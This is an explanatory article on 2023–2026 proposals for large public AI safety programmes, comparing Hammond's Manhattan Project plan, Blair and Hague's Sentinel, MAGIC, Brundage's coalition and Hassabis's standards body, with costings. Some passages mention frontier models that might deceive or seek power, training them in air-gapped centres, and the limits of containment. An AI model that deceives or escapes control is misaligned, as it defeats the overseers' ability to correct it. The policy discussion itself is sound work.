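# Proposals for large publicly funded AI safety research programmes: the "CERN for AI" and the "Manhattan Project for AI safety"

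## What did people mean by a "CERN for AI" or a "Manhattan Project for AI safety"?

"CERN for AI" and "Manhattan Project for AI safety" are names for proposed public research programmes on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the proposals date from 2023 and 2024, and they called for far larger efforts than any that governments were then funding. The first name refers to the European particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, and the second to the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Researchers, think tanks and politicians used each name for institutions with quite different tasks. Even supporters of a "CERN for AI" could disagree about whether it should build powerful AI systems at all.

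AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems reliable, testing them for dangerous abilities and keeping them under human control. Some of it is close to ordinary engineering, such as stopping a chatbot from inventing facts or from complying with forbidden requests that are cleverly phrased. Some is closer to basic science. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out what happens inside a model, which consists of billions of numbers (its weights) set by training. Much of this work needs a lot of computing power, or compute, and access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. A few companies hold most of both, so the argument for public programmes starts with those companies' incentives.

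### Why companies might do too little

The usual argument is that safety research is a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and the supplier cannot easily exclude people who have not paid. For example, once one company has paid to develop a method for detecting when a model is lying and the method is published, rivals can use it for free. Suppose the research costs *c* and brings benefits worth *b* to the company that does it and *B* to everyone else. A company interested only in profit will do the research when *b* is greater than *c*, but society gains whenever *b* + *B* is greater than *c*. Such companies will therefore not do research whose cost falls between *b* and *b* + *B*, even though it is worth doing.

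*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance as a way to regulate frontier AI, applies this reasoning to safety research. Much of what a company learns from exploratory research will spill over to others, and the study adds that the company must pay for that research up front, whatever comes of it. This is the textbook reason for public research grants, which the study calls essential here. The argument is weaker for incremental improvements, and the study leaves open how much of the safety research we will need is of each kind. Another option it describes is for a government to require AI companies to insure themselves through a mutual insurer, which would in effect push them into a joint venture on safety research.

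A second argument concerns harm to third parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, notes that many of AI's harms fall on them, and that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It gives the example of a system that people use to make fake intimate images, whose price does not reflect the harm to the victims. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one.

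The two arguments are often made together, but they call for different remedies. Liability law or regulation can make a company bear the cost of harm it causes, but will not by itself get anyone to publish a useful method. Publicly funded research produces such methods, but the funding does not make companies adopt them.

Some underinvestment in AI safety seems likely, but nobody has measured it. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and reasoned from economic principles and from other industries. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In the model, the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the provider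 may invest too little because it does not collect the full value of its own safety work. If that is right, underinvestment is mainly a problem among frontier developers, and much less so in the wider industry. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motivation for each of the three leading companies when they began, and that the values of staff and leaders may produce more safety research than incentives alone would suggest.

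Even a large shortfall in safety research would not, by itself, justify a new laboratory, because a government could give grants to the people already doing the work. The case for one big institution also depends on the work requiring equipment too expensive for any university and for some countries. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) offers CERN, the International Space Station and ITER (an experimental fusion reactor) as precedents. All three had high fixed costs, and governments pooled their money to meet them. The paper suggests that governments could do the same for frontier-model compute.

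### The two models

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a laboratory established by treaty in 1954 with twelve founding states. By 2026 it had 25 full members, whose governments fund it. According to Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, CERN's main job has been to provide equipment that no single country could afford, above all the Large Hadron Collider, which more than 10,000 scientists and engineers took a decade to design and build. CERN does fundamental science and has mostly left technical standards to others. Each member state has one vote on the governing council and sends two delegates, one for the government and one for the country's scientists. *The European Commission is playing with words*, published by Science|Business, argues that the founding convention is a more valuable legacy than any single discovery because it has become a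 tested way to organise large research programmes.

CERN's history is less tidy than advocates of an AI version often suggest when they present it as science above politics. According to Konrad Seifert, a speech at Lausanne in December 1949 led to a resolution at UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, in June 1950, followed by nearly four years of negotiation and ratification. Although the idea was popular and had strong scientific backing, it took over four years to become an organisation. Seifert argues that American officials backed the plan largely to tie West Germany into Europe and to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but he warns that his account is part storytelling, so the motives he assigns are best treated as conjecture.

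Unlike CERN, which has no set end point, the Manhattan Project had one purpose, to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. The United States Army took charge of it in 1942. British and Canadian scientists took part, but the American government was in command. The project was secret, and most of its workforce did not know what they were making. It achieved its purpose by July 1945, when its scientists tested a bomb in the New Mexico desert.

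People who called for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety" wanted a crash programme to solve safety problems, with the original project's urgency, concentration of talent and government backing. The shorter phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" can also describe a national race to build powerful AI first. Miles Brundage remarks in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the CERN and Manhattan Project labels could each refer to various things. He slightly preferred the CERN label but was not sure he wanted to keep using even that.

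### How the labels spread

The CERN comparison began as a proposal for making AI more capable. In July 2017 Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published an article in the *New York Times* about AI's shortcomings. The blog post *Gary Marcus is skeptical of AI, however...we need a new funding paradigm* (2017) reproduces its opening, in which robots fall over while opening doors and no machine can read as well as an eleven-year-old. Marcus doubted that either small university groups or larger company laboratories could fix this. According to Picciano's summary in *Gary Marx*, he recommended research on CERN's scale, with thousands of scientists and billions of dollars. Marcus later explained in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI* that he had been thinking of AI for medicine rather than safety. His original proposal already included the public-good argument that some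 problems were too complex for individual laboratories and of too little financial interest to companies like Google and Facebook.

For some years the idea had few backers. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) attributed the call for a "CERN for AI" to Marcus alone, and distinguished it from two open letters by European researchers who wanted pan-European laboratories. One of those letters came from CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, but CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* says the idea has been a signature element of the confederation's vision since 2018. CLAIRE's version focuses on European excellence, with publicly owned computing infrastructure and research that stops short of commercial products.

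In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made language models famous, people began applying the "CERN for AI" label to safety. In April Marcus revived it in a TED talk and in the *Economist*, where he and the researcher Anka Reuel called for a neutral, non-profit international agency that would look for both governance and technical solutions. His reasoning had changed with the technology. He wrote that October that every large company was making some effort on safety, but that these efforts together had not yielded much: nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to facts, or that users could not persuade it to break its rules. Ian Hogarth, an investor who went on to chair the UK's AI Safety Institute, also argued for an international research institution free of the profit motive. In May the American economist Samuel Hammond called for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety" in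 a *Politico* article that put that label into circulation. Sastry and colleagues cite Hammond among the sources for the "CERN for AI" idea, which suggests that people were using both terms loosely.

Heads of government took notice within weeks. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, took to Washington a plan for an international research body like CERN, a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and a summit on AI safety. The same month Tony Blair and William Hague, once opponents in Parliament, jointly proposed a British laboratory. In July *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considered international bodies more generally. Its author list included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the discussion had reached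 the companies whose work such bodies would affect.

Sunak held his summit that November, but the other two parts of the plan made less progress. After the follow-up summit in Seoul in 2024, Chatham House noted that there were several national safety institutes but still no single global institution for research on safer AI.

### Sorting the proposals

By then the label had so many uses that researchers began to classify them. Sastry and colleagues sort them into four groups by technical objective.

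The most general version would provide compute for any large AI research project, much as CERN provides particle beams. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argues for such a facility for academic science, comparing it to the Large Hadron Collider and the James Webb Space Telescope. He writes that the computer centres small groups of elite universities could afford to share would be at least a hundred times too small and would leave out most of the talent in academia. Safety research would be one of the facility's many uses.

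A "CERN for AI for Good" would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research. Marcus's 2017 proposal roughly fits this description. A "CERN for AI Safety" would work on one particular public good, the understanding and control of AI systems. Most people in the 2023 safety debate had this second kind in mind. Chatham House lists things it might produce, including benchmarks for how well models hold up under stress, tools for auditing them and datasets for detecting harmful bias.

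A "CERN for Frontier AI" is a much bigger step. Its members would train frontier models together, aiming to do so safely and share the benefits. The Future of Life Institute (2024) published a plan of this type, which would bring frontier training runs together in one international facility.

In 2026 the Simon Institute, a Geneva organisation that works on the international governance of technology, catalogued 14 prominent proposals, along with three existing projects that had used the label. It found four different ideas among them: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international safety institute that tests models, a way to keep Europe competitive in compute, and a joint project to build frontier models.

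Both lists include joint development of frontier models. Both also include safety, but Sastry and colleagues mean research into how to understand and control AI, while the Simon Institute means testing models that already exist. The later list has no separate heading for AI for public goods, and it adds European competitiveness. This fits the politics of the intervening years, when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, adopted the CERN comparison for her own plans.

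Some proposals fit more than one category. *CERN for AI*, by the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), a Brussels think tank, proposes an institute whose core scientific mission would be trustworthy AI, pursued through several research bets at once. ICFG also wants the institute to have compute on a competitive scale, and presents it as an answer to Europe's weak economic performance. The institute is meant to be both a safety laboratory and an instrument of industrial policy, and a reader who knows only the label cannot tell which aim would take priority if the two conflicted.

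Three plainer questions do more to separate the proposals than any list of types.

An institution that studies frontier models without building its own depends on companies for access. Chatham House expects that such a body would be unlikely to control the most capable systems itself, and would need companies to share their models, training data and design details. An institution that builds its own models avoids this dependence, but it becomes another frontier developer, with all the hazards that its founders worried about in the others.

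The proposals differ on whether the programme should be national or international. The Manhattan Project answered to one government and could move quickly and keep secrets. CERN answers to a council of states and has worked across political divides. Sastry and colleagues note that it had cooperation agreements with the Soviet Union from 1967. ICFG's proposed institute falls between the two, since it would belong to the European Union but stay open to like-minded countries outside it.

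Proposals also differ on whether private developers could carry on alongside the public project, which Brundage lists among the design choices that could lead to very different outcomes. For CLAIRE and Baldi, a public facility would add to what companies do. Sastry and colleagues suggest that if every additional frontier developer brings large safety and security risks of its own, it may be more efficient to concentrate the work in one place. They do not commit themselves to this argument, and they note that several groups trying different approaches might make faster progress on safety. Concentrating the work would take more than a laboratory, since a laboratory has no power to stop a company from training a model somewhere else. The Future of Life Institute's plan therefore pairs its "CERN for AI" with a separate monitoring agency, backed by restrictions on chip imports. Only countries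 that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could build up large amounts of compute.

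## How would the proposed institutions have worked?

### A government crash programme

A week after his *Politico* article, Samuel Hammond described what a "Manhattan Project for AI safety" would actually do, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The foundation is an American think tank. Hammond gave the project five functions:

1. Bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and head off an arms race.
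2. Draw on those companies' expertise to speed up the construction of government-owned data centres with an "air gap", meaning no connection to outside networks.
3. Compel the companies to collaborate on safety research, and to train and test risky models inside the secure centres.
4. Give academics and other outside scientists a place to study the insides of large models such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best.
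5. Provide a cloud platform where the government could train models for its own use, partly to protect sensitive data and partly as a hedge against corporate power.

Officials in the Department of Energy, or in another civilian agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would run the project as a joint venture with the companies, which would be required to take part. The companies' researchers would do much of the most dangerous work. Because the companies would be part of the venture, the project would not have to negotiate for access to their models.

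The officials would first sort AI research into tiers of risk, much as biology laboratories have safety levels. Green work, which uses or extends existing large models, could continue undisturbed. It included virtually every commercial product of 2023. Orange work includes models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4. A company planning one would have to disclose its plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the model's weights private. Red work is the machine-learning counterpart of gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. Only companies in the joint venture could do red work, and the largest training runs could take place only in a secured, government-owned data centre. The disclosure rules would apply to every AI company under American jurisdiction, including those outside the venture.

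Hammond left the exact boundaries to negotiation, though he suggested using the compute in a training run as a rough guide. Suppose the negotiators had put the red line at ten times GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI then planned a run thirty times the size of GPT-4's. OpenAI would tell the project's officials, who would class the run as red. The company would then have to train the model at a government centre under official oversight, not on its own servers or rented ones. Researchers there would test the model to its limits for behaviour such as deception or power-seeking. If somebody later found a training method that needed only a third as much compute, officials would have to lower the red line to a little over three times GPT-4's compute. Hammond did not explain when, if ever, a company could remove a red model from the centre and sell it, though this would heavily affect companies' willingness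 to cooperate.

He also wanted the government to pay for models far more powerful than any company could profitably build, including some that there was reason to think were dangerous. Companies train models they expect to sell, so nobody learns what a much larger model can do until it is cheap enough to be a product. A government that paid to train one earlier would get advance warning. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model costing ten times what a company would spend comes within the company's reach after two years, and one costing a hundred times as much does so after four. Companies' budgets were also rising, so the actual warning time would have been shorter.

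The project could itself create the system its founders feared. Hammond accepted this risk because he preferred to find out under controlled conditions whether an AI could leap to superintelligence. He argued that if such systems were as hard to control as the pessimists believed, the project might at least produce solid grounds for shutting everything down. This plan works only if containment lasts long enough for people to act on what they learn, and an air gap does not stop someone from walking out with the weights or the knowledge of how to train the model again.

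Most of the new data centres would do less alarming work. Hammond described them as primarily a jobs programme for interpretability, where much of the work was still slow and manual. OpenAI had recently used GPT-4 to write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. The explanations accounted for at least 80% of a neuron's behaviour for only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons.

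The US government never forced the companies into such a venture. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the Trump administration's approach to AI regulation as laissez-faire until the scare over Mythos, an Anthropic model.

### Laboratories that would study other people's models

*A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) proposed a laboratory with the placeholder name "Sentinel". The government would pay for it partly by winding down AI work at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, which Blair and Hague thought had failed to keep Britain at the cutting edge. A technical expert would run Sentinel, free from ordinary civil-service procedures.

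Sentinel's main task would be to work out how to examine advanced AI systems and how to control or contain them. Blair and Hague expected the laboratory to find out which existing tests were worth running. It would have to keep some of its tests secret, because a model trained on the questions might pass without being safe. The laboratory would also advise the British government and its partners on where the technology was heading. For instance, it might assess whether superintelligent systems were likely within two years, and help to coordinate a slowdown. It was meant to understand the most advanced AI without advancing it further, unless safety improved as well.

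Blair and Hague also wanted Sentinel to fund alternatives to language models, because they thought companies were concentrating on whatever they could most easily sell. They hoped for algorithms that people could interpret and control, and that might match language models if scaled up. This is in tension with the rule against pushing the frontier, since an interpretable system that matched the best language models would also be a frontier system.

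Sentinel would at first rely on companies' pledges to give it access to their existing models. Blair and Hague suggested offering companies public data for training in return. Participating governments could also refuse to buy any model above a certain level of ability until Sentinel had evaluated it, and international legislation could eventually make membership compulsory for large AI companies. The purchasing rule would be the easiest of these measures to introduce, because a government can decide what to buy without a treaty, but it would not cover models sold only to the public.

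Blair and Hague thought that nobody yet understood models well enough to write lasting rules for them, so regulators would have to do research and researchers would have to help regulate. Sentinel would become the "brain" of a British regulator and then of an international one comparable to the IAEA. They allowed five years for this, until mid-2028. Britain would start alone and let other countries join later without paying a premium. Their suggestion that the head of a frontier company's laboratory might run Sentinel seems to be a mistake, because they justified public research partly by the government's need for advice free of conflicts of interest.

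Britain's AI Safety Institute, set up in November 2023, took on some of this work, testing advanced models and researching their risks. It remained a national body, and by late 2026 there was no international regulator for it to advise.

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues outlined in July 2023 would have been international from the start, with no regulatory role. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, the leading AI companies and civil-society groups to launch it, because these groups were the most worried about the risks, but wanted broad membership later. It would have a great deal of compute and many engineers. It would recruit leading experts, some of whom would not otherwise have worked on safety, and could offer company researchers joint appointments. Everyone could use its safety findings. Member states might own its other inventions collectively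 or license them cheaply, an arrangement borrowed from CERN.

Ho and colleagues gave the job of building frontier models to the Frontier AI Collaborative, a body separate from the AI Safety Project. The Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and spread access to them. They thought it would probably do safety research too and could grow into a leading centre for it.

The AI Safety Project could not compel anyone to cooperate, so its researchers could study only what developers agreed to show them, and Ho and colleagues doubted that developers would agree easily. But they noted that different research needs different access. Someone testing a model for dangerous abilities can use much the same interface as a paying customer. Interpretability researchers need the weights and architectural details, but may not need the newest model, which is the one a company most wants to protect.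 How far this helps depends on whether findings about an older model also apply to newer ones. For example, an older model may not show the deception that a researcher wants to explain in the newest one.

Governments set up national institutes instead, and by late 2026 there was still no single global one.

### One project for the frontier

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed making one international facility the only place in the world where anyone could legally train advanced AI. They thought testing finished models was not enough, because a system's abilities might grow quickly during training.

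States would found MAGIC by treaty and ban training runs above a set size everywhere else. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), which GPT-4's training had probably already exceeded. Each member state would order its cloud companies to block larger runs, and members would verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already tracked the size of their customers' jobs. Later, members would monitor advanced chips and restrict exports of the chips, their designs and the equipment for making them to any country that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would stay legal.

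Members would have to lower the limit as AI methods became more efficient. If researchers reached the same abilities with a tenth of the compute, the limit would have to fall to 10²³ operations to keep banning systems with those abilities. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that a limit on compute might stop working altogether once advanced models became small and cheap enough.

Inside the facility, scientists would start with models at about GPT-4's level and try to produce equally capable ones that were provably safe. They would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hammond, by contrast, would have built the dangerous model to see what it did. Hausenloy and colleagues observed that governments regulate biological weapons without anyone having to engineer them first. The comparison is not very good, because people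 know roughly what a biological weapon does, and nobody in 2023 could say in advance what a much larger model would be able to do. But Hausenloy and colleagues also admitted that there was little evidence that the safer designs would work, so the laboratory could wait a very long time for proof while the ban outside the facility became harder to maintain.

Scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and risk prison for leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues cited the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can be kept secret. However, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union during the project.

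The benefits would go to every member state, beginning with scientific tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Any country could join the ban, though few of its scientists might be selected for the most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues imagined the United States and a few other countries imposing national bans that could grow into a treaty, but they did not try to show that governments would agree to any part of the proposal. By late 2026 no country had imposed such a ban.

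Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI when he wrote his plan in late 2024, hoped to build up to a single project gradually, starting with a small coalition of companies and countries that would grow until it led the world in AI. The partners would follow a fixed order, beginning with security, because it would be reckless to pool everyone's secrets where they could be stolen. They would develop tamper-resistant chips and build data centres that were both very large and very secure, whereas he said existing ones were only one or the other.

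The companies would next work on safety. They would probe each other's models for faults, which they did not generally do, and outside scientists would study the most capable models on site or through special interfaces. The partners would then consult governments and the public on how much danger to accept, and agree on a joint plan for building more powerful systems. Brundage gave the example of accepting a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of ability. The partners would wait until these steps were done before combining their compute, engineers and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human intelligence. Finally, they would spread the benefits around the world, partly by distributing weaker versions of the models.

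Brundage wanted the United States to lead at first, with early help from its closest intelligence allies and from countries that matter to chipmaking, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He thought bringing in China could not wait until much later. He also thought the work could be concentrated without concentrating power. High-stakes decisions could require consent from a wide range of parties, and randomly chosen people, who would have no company or government to protect, could make some of those decisions. He was unsure how to handle military uses.

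The coalition would start with no power to compel anyone. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match it, the first might then go to 3%, and so on. Brundage also suggested an assurance contract, which binds those who sign only once enough others have signed. Without a contract, a company that doubts the others will join will stay out to avoid the loss from joining alone, even when all of them would be better off inside. The contract removes that risk, but a company might still gain more by letting its rivals sign and then racing past them. Brundage argued that the pooled project would have too much compute and talent for an outsider to catch up. That is plausible once most of the leading developers have joined, but much less so while each has committed only 1% of its compute.

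He left open whether the law would eventually forbid rival frontier projects. The plan would not cover less capable AI. As of September 2026, the leading companies had not merged their research, though three of them were discussing something more modest.

### From a CERN to a standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he sometimes talks about an "international CERN equivalent for AI", in which the best researchers would take the final steps towards AGI together while philosophers, social scientists and economists helped to work out what people wanted from the technology. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* quotes these remarks from a Bloomberg interview at Davos in January 2026. The interviewer had asked whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one. He said he thought he would, and that he had always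 dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came near.

Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on some minimum standards, and that cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, also said he would prefer a slower pace but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. As Nonzero points out, it is easy to favour a pause that nobody expects to happen. Hassabis did not name founding members, give a budget or say what Google would hand over.

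Six months later, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis set out a much more definite plan for a different kind of institution, an American standards body funded mostly by the industry. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under federal oversight. Companies would at first submit their models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being released in the American market. Like Sentinel, the body would eventually write tests that the companies could not see in advance, and it could coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough. Hassabis did not mention a CERN in this plan, and the body would not bring the companies' researchers together to build AGI.

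Hassabis hoped that an American start would lead to international standards, and told Axios that he wanted the body operating before the end of the year. Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026) reports that by August he was moving away from the daily running of Google DeepMind and using the change to press for independent oversight. In mid-September, OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later, Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies had first wanted federal oversight but were reportedly planning their own authority. Without government backing, such a body could hold companies only to what they had agreed to.

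The table applies the same three questions to each design.

| Design | Build frontier models or study them? | National or international? | Would rival frontier developers have to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project for AI safety | Both | National (United States) | No, but they would have to do the riskiest training in government data centres |
| Sentinel | Study | National at first, then international | No |
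| AI Safety Project | Study | International | No |
| MAGIC | Build, with proof of safety at each step | International | Yes |
| Brundage's coalition | Build, after work on security and safety | International, under American leadership at first | Left open |
| Hassabis's "CERN equivalent" | Build | International | Not stated |
| Hassabis's standards body | Study | National at first (United States) | No |

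## How much money and computing power was asked for, and how much was given?

People who proposed large programmes in 2023 and 2024 arrived at their figures in different ways. Some asked for a share of existing research budgets, and others cited a famous project and its cost. ICFG, a Brussels think tank, added up the cost of the chips, buildings and staff that its proposed European institute would need.

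### A share of the budget

In May 2024, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an appeal by 25 researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The paper called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use, which it described as comparable to their spending on making AI more capable. The two are comparable only if a good part of the budget goes to something else, such as applications. A company that put a third into safety and the rest into capabilities would spend twice as much on capabilities as on safety.

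The money was for two groups of problems. The first was making AI systems reliably safe. This meant overseeing models that can produce false but convincing answers, getting them to behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, and understanding how they work inside. The second was governing AI while that work remained unfinished. This included defences against misuse and better tests for dangerous abilities, since the tests of the time could sometimes detect such an ability but could not reliably rule it out. Besides ordinary grants, Bengio and colleagues suggested prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy something that nobody has yet invented.

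Asking for a share of AI investment, rather than a fixed sum, lets safety funding keep up with the industry. Bengio and colleagues estimate that investment in training the best models is tripling every year. At that rate, a fixed sum equal to a third of one year's investment would be less than 4% of the investment two years later.

Bengio and colleagues justified the one-third figure by arguing that safety research was neglected, citing estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. They did not base it on an estimate of what the research would cost, and they admitted that nobody knew whether technical work could solve the problems in time. What the demand would require also depends heavily on what counts as safety. A company could meet much of it by relabelling work it would do anyway, such as making a coding assistant less prone to errors.

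### The price of something else

Writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond put the cost of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money. He called this pocket change for the American government, about a sixth of what he said the country had lost to fraudulent unemployment claims during the pandemic. He used the figure to argue that the United States could afford a crash programme, not to estimate what one would cost. He thought "several billion dollars" would be enough for the experimental training runs he wanted.

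He put the cost of training GPT-4 at up to $200 million, so $5 billion, for example, would have paid for one run costing 25 times as much. That sum might not also have covered the secure data centres or the interpretability researchers who were to work in them. By comparison, the Manhattan Project spent roughly nine tenths of its money on factories and the production of uranium and plutonium, and only a small part on designing the bomb.

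According to LBC's *UK should set up 'national lab' to become world leader in AI* (2023), Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel, the British laboratory they proposed, to have enough resources to work at the cutting edge, and cited DeepMind's budget of £1 billion a year as a reference. That budget is a reasonable guide to the cost of employing several hundred of the world's best AI researchers and giving them computers. It is less useful for estimating Sentinel's needs, since DeepMind built frontier models and Sentinel was mainly supposed to examine them.

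### Adding up the parts

ICFG, now the Centre for Future Generations, published its costing in September 2024. The proposed institute would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which combines two AI chips, and house them on no more than five campuses. The estimated total was €31.5 billion over three years. The published assumptions are detailed enough for readers to recalculate it.

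| Item | Assumptions | Result (€ billion) | ICFG's printed figure (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Networking | 28% of the chips' cost within racks, 15% between racks | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts (MW) at €14 million per MW | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year for three years | 4.5 | 4.5 |
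| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour for three years | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Other operations | Lump sum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 31.5 | 31.5 |

ICFG's energy figure of €1.5 billion is too high on its own assumptions. The computers would draw 470 MW at full load. ICFG expected them to run at 80% of that, or 376 MW, and added a quarter for cooling and other overheads, which brings the figure back to 470 MW. Over three years (26,280 hours), they would use about 12.4 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost €0.86 billion at 7 cents each. The price would have to be about 12 cents to reach €1.5 billion. ICFG's networking figure is too low by almost the same amount, so the errors barely affect the total.

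Chips, networking and buildings make up almost four fifths of the cost, so the total depends far more on the number of chips than on the price of electricity. This costing also rests on a comparison, because ICFG chose 200,000 chips to make the institute competitive with the leading companies by 2026 and did not derive the number from the needs of safety research. OpenAI and xAI were due to have campuses with 100,000 superchips each by 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft were planning much bigger ones for the years after. An institute with the same staff and running costs but a tenth of the hardware would need about €8 billion over three years on the same assumptions.

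ICFG wanted so much compute because it expected any promising method to need testing at large scale, and it thought good researchers would not come without the machines. It also wanted to pursue three to ten research programmes at once, because it believed companies were copying one another and might all be heading towards the same dead end. One programme might combine language models with formal logic. Another might develop systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour, an approach that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was already funding with £59 million. ICFG also suggested building systems that imitate human reasoning in limited, predictable ways, and working on interpretability, where it thought further progress would take a great deal of compute.

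Only part of the €31.5 billion was for safety. The institute would also train large general-purpose models, partly for their economic value. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) kept the estimate at €30–35 billion and listed four kinds of work: basic research on interpretability and reliability, scaling up promising methods, applications to social problems, and hardware. Only the first is plainly safety research. They expected most of the money to come from the European Union, member countries and private partners, and some from licences and renting out computers.

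ICFG's plan averages €10.5 billion a year over three years. CERN runs on very roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year, or about €1.4 billion, so the AI version would have cost more than seven times as much. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), puts the largest cloud companies' commitments to computing infrastructure at over $300 billion in 2025 alone. ICFG's yearly average is about 4% of that. The three-year total probably understates the long-run cost of staying competitive, because the institute would have to replace its chips every few years.

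### What governments gave researchers to compute with

No government built anything like this, but several started schemes that give researchers time on powerful computers. These schemes are closer to what Baldi wanted for academic science than to an AI safety laboratory.

The American scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024, a year after a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on such a resource over six years. The pilot relied on contributions from federal agencies and companies. Researchers, teachers and students across the country can use it. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), it reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

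GovExec (2026) reports that the NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of the NSF's research infrastructure. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. The award, which comes to $7 million a year, pays for coordination, a single website, training and user support. It doesn't measure the value of the computing time, because the computers come from elsewhere, including the more than 25 private partners that NSF mentions. One of NAIRR's goals is to advance "AI interpretability, security and trust", but this doesn't guarantee safety researchers a set share of the resource, which they use alongside people working on fusion or public health.

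When the UK government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), then a £300 million network of supercomputers, according to its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The same government promised another £500 million for the AIRR and £800 million for a very large general-purpose supercomputer in Edinburgh.

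In August 2024 the new Labour government dropped both of these later promises. DSIT told the BBC (*Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*) that the previous government had never put the £1.3 billion into the department's budget. The Conservatives replied that officials had expected the department to underspend. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine. The original £300 million survived because the government had already distributed it, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*.

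Less than a year later, the same government revived both projects. In July 2025, DSIT committed over £1 billion to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030 and up to £750 million for Edinburgh. Spending on the AIRR would rise gradually, to over £300 million in 2029. The plan guarantees the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) its own allocation for testing models and studying frontier risks, but does not specify the amount.

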